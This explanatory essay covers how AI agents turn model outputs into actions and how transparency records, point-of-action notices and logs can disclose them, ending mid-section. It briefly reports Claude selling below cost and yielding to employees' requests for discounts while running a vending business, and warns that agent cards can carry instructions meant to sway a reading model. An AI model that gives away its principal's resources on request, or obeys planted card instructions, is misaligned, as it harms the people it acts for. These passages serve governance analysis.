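# Transparency records and point-of-action disclosures for AI agents

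## Agents that act, and two ways of disclosing what they do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools. It can send messages, spend money, edit records and delete files, and some of these actions affect people who have never used the agent. Disclosure is one way to keep agents answerable, and it has two main kinds. A *transparency record* is a standing, versioned and publicly citable description of what an agent does, what permissions it has and who is responsible for it. A *point-of-action notice* is information given to a person about one specific action just before it takes effect, with or without a request for approval. The effectiveness of either depends on how a model's output becomes an action, whether anyone can undo that action, and who bears the result.

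### From a request to a change in the world

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model changes nothing outside itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that run on company computers without the company's approval, counts software as an agent when it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for acting on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. This definition is deliberately wide and covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model; engineers often call the program that runs the loop the "harness". The similar phrase "agentic AI" usually means something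 larger. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses it only for systems in which several agents divide up a complex goal and pursue it over long periods.

*Sapien* (2026), which describes software for enforcing rules on agents, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to execute the bank transfer that the user emailed Alice about. The harness sends the model this request, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The first call might be a search of the mailbox for messages to Alice. The harness checks whether the rules allow the call, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next round. That text now includes the amount and the account number, so the model next outputs a call to the bank's transfer tool.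 If the rules allow this call too, the harness sends it to the bank, which transfers the money. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete.

The mailbox search only gathered information, while the transfer had an effect outside the agent. But the transfer existed only as text until the harness forwarded the call, so a person or a rule could have blocked it before then with nothing to undo.

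The permission check in the middle of this path can be weaker than it sounds. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, the agent finds one for $847, and the permission for the task allows at most $1,500. A check at the payment tool can compare the amount with the limit and confirm the destination and the card's owner. But the researchers found no standard way for software to represent the step from "book the cheapest flight" to "charge exactly $847". In practice, the check often tests what the agent's login allows, which is usually broader than the request. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*,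 give the example that access to a shared calendar does not include the authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

The difference between a chatbot and a model running in a loop is clearest when the model's judgement is poor. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. By the end of the month the business had lost money. Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A chatbot with the same weakness would have given bad advice about prices, which people could have ignored.

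### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The sums in that experiment were trivial. Whether a mistake matters depends partly on its size and partly on whether anyone can put it right. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by the second of these. Reading a file or querying a database leaves the world as it was, so there is nothing to undo. An action *a* is *reversible* if some second action *a*⁻¹ exactly cancels it:

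exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec means carrying out an action, the small circle means "after", and id means no change. Creating a file is reversible, since deleting the file restores the earlier state. An action is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leads to a state that the person can accept. Booking a ticket is compensable when the airline lets the buyer cancel for a fee, because the buyer can get out of the trip but loses the fee. An action is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or compensation would be prohibitively burdensome, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data. The scheme resembles database research of the 1980s, in which engineers paired each step of a long transaction with another step that would compensate for it. A more capable model does not move an action from one class to another, since even a model that plans well cannot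 call back a payment that has settled.

The class depends on circumstances as well as on the command. Deleting a file is permanent without a backup, and even a backup may not be enough to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party on whose authority the action was taken must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log can meet only the first condition, so it is not enough by itself. Restoration can also do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of text files, they recovered the original text exactly but erased what another writer had added since.

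The two papers classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent message as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can later delete the message, because deletion does not make anyone forget what they read. The stricter view seems better for deciding what to disclose beforehand, because a person about to approve a message needs to know that a correction will not restore the earlier state. In this wide sense, an *irreversible action* is any action whose effects nobody can fully undo, even if a refund or a correction makes up for some of them. This includes buying the ticket with the cancellation fee.

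Each action also has a *commit point*, the last moment at which somebody can still stop it. *Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's steps as transactions, counts an effect as committed once it becomes durable or visible from outside, for instance when the system dispatches it to a service or a user. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies seven points at which a control system can step in, from planning to writing the audit entry. Its last chance to stop an action without having to compensate anyone comes as the call crosses the system's boundary. The commit point can come after the user's click. A mail program that holds every message for ten seconds after "send" delays the commit point by ten seconds, and a shop that lets customers withdraw an order until the evening delays it by hours. A request for approval is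 useful only before the commit point. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a request made after the payment or delivery records consent too late.

### The people around an action

The *principal* is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. (Surapani and colleagues use the word more broadly, for every entity whose authority bears on a tool call, including agents and tools.) *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent's user is often another agent, so finding the principal can mean following a chain of requests back to the person who started it. The *operator* is the organisation or person that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Operators choose the model and the tools, set the rules and issue the credentials. Someone who runs a home-made agent on a laptop is both principal and operator.

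An *affected party* is anyone whose money, data, work or rights an agent's action changes, whether or not that person uses the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives as examples the recipient of an email an agent sends, the audience of a post it publishes and the holder of an account it modifies. The email's recipient may not know that an AI system sent it. An *auditor* examines afterwards whether the operator followed its own rules and those of others, and so needs to know which rules and permissions were in force when the agent acted.

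In simple cases the principal and the affected party are the same person, but a design also has to handle cases where they differ. Suppose two colleagues, Maria and Tom, are flying to a conference on one reservation, which Maria made. Maria falls ill and tells her agent to cancel her flight. The airline's cancellation tool takes a booking reference, and Maria's login is valid for the whole booking, so the permission check passes. A prompt asks Maria whether to cancel the reservation, and she says yes because she has just asked for a cancellation. The airline releases both seats and refunds part of the fare to Maria's card, and Tom learns of it at the check-in desk.

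Maria gave her consent, but Tom bears the loss. He had no part in the request, never saw the prompt, and has no access to the agent or its log. He may not even know that an agent was involved. If someone had told him the night before, a new seat on the same flight might have compensated him at little cost, but that was no longer possible once the plane had left. Shi and DiFranzo, whose examples include a cancelled fellow passenger, conclude that the consent of the person who delegates a task does not settle whether an action that changes someone else's affairs was legitimate.

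### The record, the notice and the log

Maria's prompt was a disclosure of a sort, but it did not help Tom at all. Disclosure can serve separate purposes, and the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* lists several, including giving people a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do, making them aware that they are dealing with one, and giving anyone a system has harmed the information to challenge its output. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes three measures for agents: identifiers that show which agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs.

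The *action log*, which is separate from the record and the notice, is the stored evidence of what the agent did, under what authority and with what result.

| | When it exists | Whom it addresses | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency record | Before the agent is in use and for as long as it runs, in successive versions | Anyone, including people who will never use the agent | How does this agent handle actions of this kind, and who answers for it? |
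| Point-of-action notice | Just before the commit point of one action | Whoever can still stop the action, and sometimes the people it will affect | What is about to happen, and is there still time to prevent it? |
| Action log | From the action onwards, for as long as the operator keeps it | The operator and auditors; affected parties through extracts | What did the agent do in this case, on whose authority, and what came of it? |

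Standing public records already exist for a wider class of systems. Under the British government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies*, public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a public online repository. The *Algorithmic transparency template* (2021) splits each record into a short, plain summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists such as journalists and researchers. In a record of the agent in Maria's case, the operator might state that the agent can cancel reservations, that it asks first, and that a certain company handles complaints. The record could not mention her reservation, because the operator wrote it before she booked. A record describes an *action class*, a group of actions with the same kind of consequence and the same rule, such as spending, sending or deleting.

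The notice and the log both describe a single action, the notice before the commit point and the log after it. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, ask for a log with at least three sorts of entry: the agent's changes of state from start to finish, the detailed steps of its work, and each exchange with a human. Their sample log, for an agent that writes group emails, shows a request for approval and a reply telling the agent to change the date of the event. They also warn that knowing what happened is different from knowing why it happened and who is responsible. A log becomes a disclosure to people outside the operator's staff only when the operator shows them part of it, and both sides then need a way to refer to the same event. They can use an *action identifier*, a reference number that ties an action to its notice, its log entry and any later complaint.

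### Oversight and contestation

*Oversight* is the ability of a responsible person to understand, stop or correct an agent. *Contestation* is the process of challenging an action and obtaining a review and, where due, a remedy. People often call both "accountability", which hides how little they have in common in practice.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Overseers must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Contestation, by contrast, starts with the person who suffered the consequences, often an outsider who lacks both that understanding and that control. That person needs a body that can question the operator, reach a judgement and require a correction. Shi and DiFranzo point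 out that a log may serve as evidence before such a body but cannot replace it.

Maria's prompt was an instrument of oversight because it came before the commit point and went to someone who could refuse. If it had said that the reservation covered two passengers, she would probably have stopped. But if she had clicked through anyway, the prompt would not have helped Tom, because it would have disappeared from her screen and never appeared on his. If the agent had instead emailed Tom a full account of what it had done an hour after the cancellation, he could have complained and perhaps got his money back, but it would have been too late for anyone to save his seat.

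The two purposes do not correspond one-to-one with the notice and the log, because some oversight happens slowly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who halts a single output in real time from the developers who study many outputs over days or weeks and then change the system. An operator who found a dozen cases like Tom's in the log could make the cancellation tool ask for passengers' names. That would be good oversight, but an operator can correct the agent without compensating the person, and vice versa, so Tom could still be out of pocket.

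Developers and Tom also need different amounts of detail. Developers looking for the fault need the whole sequence of calls and errors. Tom needs to know only which action concerned him, what authority the agent claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The full log would show him Maria's messages about her illness and might still not include a contact for corrections.

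## What a transparency record contains and how it is made citable

Tom, who lost his seat when a colleague's agent cancelled their shared booking, would want to know which organisation runs the agent, whether it was allowed to cancel for two people at once, and where he can complain. A transparency record helps him only if the operator has already answered such questions in it. The table lists ten fields that a record needs, with made-up entries for an agent that manages travel bookings.

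| No. | Field | Question it answers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator and contact | Who answers for the agent, and how can an outsider reach them? | Company name, role of the responsible manager, a team email address |
| 2 | Purpose | What is the agent for, and what is it not for? | Changes and cancels bookings for customers; gives no visa advice |
| 3 | Underlying model | Which model produces the agent's outputs, in which version? | Supplier, model name, dated version |
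| 4 | Tools and data access | What can the agent read and reach? | Airline booking system; customer's mailbox, read-only |
| 5 | Permissions by action class | What may it do with that access? | Spending: up to a set limit. Cancelling: yes. Deleting accounts: no |
| 6 | Approval rules | Which actions need somebody's consent, and whose? | Cancelling: the account holder, who sees the names of all passengers |
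| 7 | What can be undone | Until when, by whom and at what cost? | The airline may resell a cancelled seat at once; fare partly refundable |
| 8 | Known failures | Where has the agent gone wrong before? | Has cancelled whole reservations when the user meant one passenger |
| 9 | Evaluations | Who tested which version, and with what result? | Error rate on 500 test cancellations, with date and version |
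| 10 | Complaints | How can someone challenge an action, including a person who never used the agent? | Form that asks for a booking reference but no account |

Software that only predicts or classifies does not act, so its documentation can leave out permissions, approval rules and how to undo actions. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on the views of practitioners, proposes that an agent's description cover the tools it uses, its level of autonomy and "evidence of least privilege". Least privilege means that the agent has only the access its task requires, rather than all of its user's permissions. Maria's agent lacked least privilege, since its login covered both passengers.

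The paper's levels of autonomy run from task-level to fully autonomous, but a single label for the whole agent would hide differences between its actions. The booking agent searches without asking, asks before it cancels a reservation, and cannot delete an account. A separate entry for each class of action would show readers what might happen to a reservation, and anyone filing a complaint could cite the exact entry.

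The record needs to state which version of the agent each evaluation and known failure applies to. If the operator tested the agent in March and replaced the model in May, the March results describe an agent that is no longer running.

### The British standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a useful working model because public bodies have completed more than a hundred records that anyone can read. The government designed it in 2021 for algorithms that inform decisions, and it has no field for permissions by action class.

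The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides a record into two tiers. The first, a summary for the general public, has only four fields: name, description, web address and contact email. The second covers ownership, purpose, the tool's place in a wider process, technical details, data and risks. The guidance includes an example with every field filled in for a fictional council that allocates school places by algorithm. The council names the head of its education division as the person responsible, reports about 3,000 decisions a year, and explains that officers can override the software. Parents have two weeks to appeal, and an appeal is likely to succeed only if the council applied its admissions criteria wrongly. The appeals entry is a good model for field 10 because it gives parents the grounds for an appeal as well as the deadline.

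A central government body must publish a record for a tool in pilot or full use if the tool has a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) includes a chatbot on a government website, but excludes a scheduling tool that sends internal diary invitations and a tool that drafts emails and fills in internal forms. Whether a tool is in scope depends on whom it interacts with and which decisions it influences, much more than on what it can do unaided. An internal agent with permission to delete case files would need a record only if somebody noticed that a deletion could affect a claimant.

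The duty dates from 6 February 2024 and rests on policy, not legislation. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that the government enforces it through spending controls. A team seeking money for a tool in scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. The instructions to applicants are softer. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that answers "no" must give its reasons but is not automatically rejected.

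Even so, publication rose sharply after the mandate. In May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government's Data in government blog. That leaves about six from the first two and a half years. By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site. An undated count of GOV.UK's search index (*Document type*) gives 155 record pages.

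It is hard to tell what share of government tools these records cover. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the standard, reports in its roadmap that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. This excludes the departments' agencies and any newer tools, and Murray concedes that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (September 2026), Open Rights Group called the public sector's adoption of AI opaque and unaccountable. The GDS roadmap also lists a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records increase public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

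Before a record goes online, a central team checks that a general reader can understand it and that all applicable fields are complete. Nobody in this process tests whether the entries are true, and the standard's guidance states that the check is not an assurance of the tool itself.

### A published record: GOV.UK Chat

GDS published *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* on 7 October 2025 (DSIT is its parent department). This is the record for GOV.UK Chat, a GDS chatbot that answers questions about government guidance in a mobile app. The chatbot cannot change anything outside the conversation, so it is not yet an agent, but it uses the same sort of model as agents do. GDS's *GOV.UK app* describes plans to give it "agentic loops" by March 2027 and further agentic capabilities later.

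The entries on ownership are good. They name the team, the role of the responsible director and a shared email address, and they identify Anthropic as the outside supplier, with its company registration number. A reader can also work out how the chatbot produces an answer. GDS keeps a searchable database of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 pieces. The software first rejects any question that appears to contain a phone number, an email address or a card number. For other questions, it finds the pieces closest in meaning and passes them to the language model, which composes an answer from them. A language model then checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it. GDS stores questions and answers for twelve months.

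The model entry is the most exact in the record. It gives the full identifier of the Claude Sonnet 4 version in use, including its date, 14 May 2025. If Anthropic later found a fault in that version, a reader could tell that it applied to GOV.UK Chat as the record describes it. A separate help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), says only that the chatbot runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude, which could mean any of several versions.

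GDS describes its evaluation methods in detail, including automatic scoring of factual precision, manual checks of accuracy and completeness, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, but it gives no results. Elsewhere it describes the current version as "beating industry standards" without naming a standard or a figure. The entry for human review leaves the checking to users, who can follow links to the source pages. Under appeals, GDS writes that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That may be accurate, but the record lists only an email address, with no procedure for someone who missed a tax deadline because of a wrong answer.

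The record also became out of date. Under "scale of use", it describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would remove access. That description was still there in June, although GDS had made the chatbot available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had used the chatbot between March and the official launch. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of that launch. The standard's guidance recommends a review every few months, and GDS had updated the help page in March but left this part of the record unchanged.

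The Department for Work and Pensions published a weaker record in December 2025 for a much busier system. *DWP: Conversational Platform* describes a telephone assistant that asks callers why they are ringing and refers them to a website or puts them through to an adviser. It handles about a million calls a month. The department does publish results for this system, including 97% success in recognising speech. But the record lists both the contact email and the model version as "N/A", although the department tunes the speech recognition every month and updates the language component every quarter. A caller misdirected by the assistant in spring could not find out whether the same software was still running in summer.

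### What makes a record citable

Someone who relies on a record may have to prove months later what it said. The record therefore needs a stable address, a dated version number, preserved copies of older versions, a log of changes and numbered clauses. Tom could then cite "booking agent record, version 3.2 of 14 May 2026, clause 6.2" in a complaint, and the citation would still lead to the wording he relied on even if the operator rewrote the clause in June.

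The British system provides part of this. Each record has its own page in the repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, which users can search by organisation, function, date and phase of use, including "retired". GOV.UK archives earlier dated versions, and records of retired tools stay available. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard – Previous versions* provides an old edition of the standard itself and lists what changed from version 1.1 to 2.1.

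OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022) required a unique number for every record, but the repository's current metadata have no field for one. Field numbers are also unreliable. Field 3.4 covers human review in the telephone assistant's record but staff or user training in GOV.UK Chat's, where human review is at 3.2, probably because the two teams filled in different editions of the template. The telephone assistant's record also refers readers to "2.4.1.1" and "2.4.3.6". These numbers come from the guidance and match nothing on the published page, which omits the first digit. A notice citing "field 3.4" would therefore also need to name the record and the edition of the standard.

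Dates can mislead in a similar way. The standard's guidance carries a single date, 5 January 2023, yet it discusses a policy the government announced in February 2024. The update history of its parent page, *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), explains the mismatch by showing a revision on 8 May 2025. A reader who cited the guidance by its visible date would be citing a text that did not yet exist on that date.

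An outside project in Australia offers a better pattern for a change log. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* keeps dated copies of the regulator's public statement on its use of AI and sorts the changes by importance. It marks the removal of a heading in November 2025 as cosmetic. It marks the changes of March 2026 as substantive and itemises them: the regulator added a process for assessing the impact of AI systems and mandatory staff training. An affected party needs this distinction, because a log that gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new spending permission is hardly more useful than no log.

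Copies can also go missing, or an operator can quietly edit them. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a text, can reveal such edits because changing even one character changes the code. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a directory that stores each agent's definition as an unchangeable file and refers to it by its fingerprint. If a complaint included the fingerprint, a reviewer could check that the operator had produced the same text the complainant read.

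This matters more for agents than for conventional software, which usually changes when its maker releases a new version, so one version number covers the whole program. An agent has several parts that can change separately. The supplier may replace the model. The operator may edit the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, and one new sentence can alter what the agent does. Someone may connect another tool. The agent's memory, the information it carries over from earlier tasks, can grow with every use without anyone deciding to change it. *AGENT-O* (2026), a scheme for describing health-care agents, therefore has separate entries for model versions, running copies of those models, workflow, memory and tools.

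GOV.UK Chat already has some of this variety. Its database takes in new text whenever a department publishes or revises a page, so the same question can get different answers on different days with no change to the model. The chatbot also uses a person's earlier messages to interpret new ones, and the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* says users can continue a conversation over several sessions.

An agent's memory changes too often for an operator to publish a new record each time. The operator could instead issue a new version whenever a change makes an entry in the record wrong, and give the model, prompt, tools and permissions their own version numbers within the record. For memory, the record can describe what the agent retains, how long it keeps it and who can erase it, while the action log captures what was in memory when the agent acted. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret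 could publish only the prompt's fingerprint, which would let an auditor check later which prompt was in use.

### System cards and agent cards

Two other kinds of document resemble transparency records. The older kind began in the late 2010s with model cards, which briefly describe a model's purpose, design and training data. Standard-setters are still working at that level. NIST, the US standards institute, plans templates for datasets and models in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The newer kind, system cards, goes further and covers the risks of a deployed system "as a whole", in the words of *Knowledge Cards* (2026). Developers such as OpenAI publish them.

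A system card may contain far more testing than any operator could afford, but the developer writes it before thousands of operators connect the model to their own tools, so it cannot cover what a particular agent may spend or delete. *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operating constraints, and criticises system cards for describing how developers trained and tested a system without specifying how it must behave in use. An operator's record should cite the system card for the exact model version and add what only the operator knows. GOV.UK Chat's record does this only partly, because its entry for model architecture is a link to Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 rather than to the system card.

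The other kind is for machines. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent's server publishes an Agent Card, a small structured file at a fixed place on its website. The sample card in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for a data-analysis agent, lists the agent's name, version number, address, accepted login methods, and skills with example requests, such as running a statistical test on two groups. Another agent can read the card, decide that a skill fits its task, and send the task over.

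Tom would get little from such a card. It explains how a caller can use the agent, and the sample has no entry for approval, reversibility or complaints. The card may also mislead other agents, because its descriptions are ordinary sentences that a language model reads when it chooses where to send work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) warns that a card can contain false claims about an agent's abilities, or instructions meant to sway the model reading it. A digital signature can prove who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

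*Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes a replacement, AgentFacts, in which outside auditors can sign individual claims and withdraw their signatures within a second. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* gives an example in which an accredited body would vouch for an agent's compliance with American health-privacy rules, rather than the owner just stating it on the agent's card. Public records could also have outsiders vouch for claims, since the British check covers only language and completeness.

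| | British transparency record | Developer's system card | A2A Agent Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The public body that uses the tool | The company that built the model or system | Whoever runs the agent's server |
| Who checks it | A central team, for clarity and completeness | The developer, and any outside testers it brings in | Nobody by default; a signature proves origin only |
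| Who can read it | The general public (tier 1), specialists (tier 2) | Mostly specialists | Other agents and programmers |
| What it leaves out | Permissions by action class, what can be undone | The operator's tools, rules and complaints route | Responsibility to third parties |

An operator could keep a public record and an Agent Card consistent by generating both from the same data and including the card's version number in the record. Otherwise the two will diverge, as GOV.UK Chat's record and help page did.

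### How much to publish

Operators mainly object that full publication helps attackers, gives away trade secrets, and produces long documents that nobody reads. Britain responds by varying the level of detail and requiring operators to justify what they withhold.

The standard's guidance acknowledges that a fraudster could use a detailed description of a fraud detector to avoid it. For most tools, it recommends a vaguer entry rather than none. It gives less weight to general worries about hacking, on the grounds that obscurity is a weak defence and that a tool endangered by the modest detail in a record probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. This argument is persuasive for ordinary software, whose makers can fix a known vulnerability, but less so for language models. GDS reports in its own record that outside testers found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall but could not guarantee that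 every attempt to make it misbehave would fail. When an operator cannot fully fix a vulnerability, an exact list of the tools behind the system is of some use to an attacker.

If a record stated that an agent pays invoices below £500 without asking for approval, someone would send it invoices for £490. The operator could instead publish the rule that payments above a set limit need a manager's approval, and disclose the figure only to auditors. But the rule in Tom's case, that an account holder must see every passenger's name before a cancellation, gives an attacker nothing useful, so there is no security reason to withhold it.

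Under the scope and exemptions policy, a public body decides what to leave out by imagining that it has written a complete record and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It publishes what it would have to release, and removes or makes less specific what it could lawfully refuse. If it could refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing, though the policy says this is likely to be rare. A withheld field keeps its number in the record and is marked "EXEMPT" with a reason. In one of the policy's two model entries, the reason is only "National security". The other explains that details of the datasets could help hostile actors evade the tool, and names the relevant section of the Act. The longer entry is much more useful to anyone who wants to dispute the decision, and it reveals hardly anything more.

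The policy is firm that companies with commercial secrets should be comfortable with this degree of openness if they want to sell algorithms for use on the public. Public bodies should tell them so in the invitation to tender, because a department has much less leverage once it has signed the contract. The policy does not cover private operators, and a company that builds its agent on another firm's model may not know the details needed for a record.

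The two tiers solve the problem of length only if the first contains the right information. GOV.UK Chat's public summary is one sentence about quick, personalised answers. The warning that those answers may be wrong appears much further down, in the entries on training and risks, where GDS explains that it also warns users in the app. That placement may be tolerable for a chatbot with warnings on the screen. But an affected party such as Tom never sees the agent's screen, so the short tier of an agent's record would have to include the agent's irreversible actions and how to complain about them.

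## What a record cannot do by itself

A public record is useful even without a notice or a log. Anyone can read it before the agent has harmed anybody, and when several companies answer the same questions, journalists, auditors and regulators can compare the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company might disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes in the indicators and the companies included, but some developers had also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Outsiders could notice the omission only because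 they still had the 2024 report.

Publishing a claim also lets outsiders test it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent called Comet. Perplexity publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity was also using undeclared crawlers with generic names to reach sites that had blocked it. If Perplexity had published nothing, Cloudflare could still have complained about the crawling but would have had no statement to hold the company to.

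Filling in a record can change how an operator behaves, even if nobody reads it. Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people for *Algorithm Registers*, a study of the Dutch public registers of government algorithms, and found signs of a "disciplining effect". *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) explains that this happens because officials who register a system have to ask themselves whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks.

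### Public information on thirty agents

Few companies publish anything like a full record of an agent. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate products and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to carry out general tasks with little supervision, work off the shelf, and have either a large public following or an important company behind it. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, five are browser agents, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The results describe the market as of 31 December 2025.

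The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these gaps, 135 were among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, so more than half of those fields lacked information, compared with about one in twelve elsewhere. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Developers published capability scores for nine agents.

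Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 of the 30 agents as highly autonomous, so nine of those had none. The count of four may be too high, because the index entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model, and elsewhere in their paper Staufer and colleagues say only two agents have a dedicated card.

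The findings on approval show how much a reader would need to know about each product. Three agents that work through a command line ask before they edit a file or run a command. Four browser agents ask only before riskier steps, such as logging in or paying. Comet proceeds without asking once it has a task. Breeze, a business platform from HubSpot, requires approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run in the background without it. A record that listed Breeze as requiring approval would describe the default setting correctly but would be wrong for some of the people whose data those background agents change.

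Monitoring varies just as much. Ten agents show the user a detailed trace of their actions, and six show a summary. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a message when the user reaches a limit. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four autonomous agents have none. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

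For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers. The researchers also conclude that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, but their method cannot quite establish this because they read documents and did not test behaviour. An agent that always identifies itself could still be among the 21 if its developer never documented this. The missing documentation matters too, because someone who receives a strange email cannot look up whether the agent would have identified itself.

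### Clear actions, unclear remedies

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents to see whether a reader could work out who could stop, check, repair or challenge an agent's action. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The researchers counted a function as clear only if the document described it explicitly and in enough detail to show what it did.

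| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

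Under the coding rules, asking the same model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. Many documents were coded "partial", mostly because they mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or which effects anyone can undo. The one clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing AI systems that people can challenge. None of the documents about a working agent clearly explained how to dispute something it had done, although 30 of the 63 clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties.

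The audit is good evidence that the public literature on agents explains action much better than remedy, but it cannot show how often deployed agents lack remedies. It covers only what is publicly visible, so a company might have an excellent complaints team that none of these documents mention. A research paper on how well agents book flights also need not cover refunds. The 17 other documents show the same pattern, with tools clear in 11, checkpoints in one and recovery in none, but 17 is a small number. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents deliberately rather than at random, and included only those that showed at least one mechanism connecting a model to outside action, which must have raised the count for tools. One main coder did the work, with no measure of whether a second would have agreed.

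### Who reads a record

Suppose an operator published all of this. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the British government, gives some idea of who would read it. The research firm recruited 36 members of the public, of whom 32 completed a month of online tasks and video discussions. The participants considered three uses of algorithms by public bodies: scoring recorded job interviews, deciding where to send police officers, and reading number plates in a car park.

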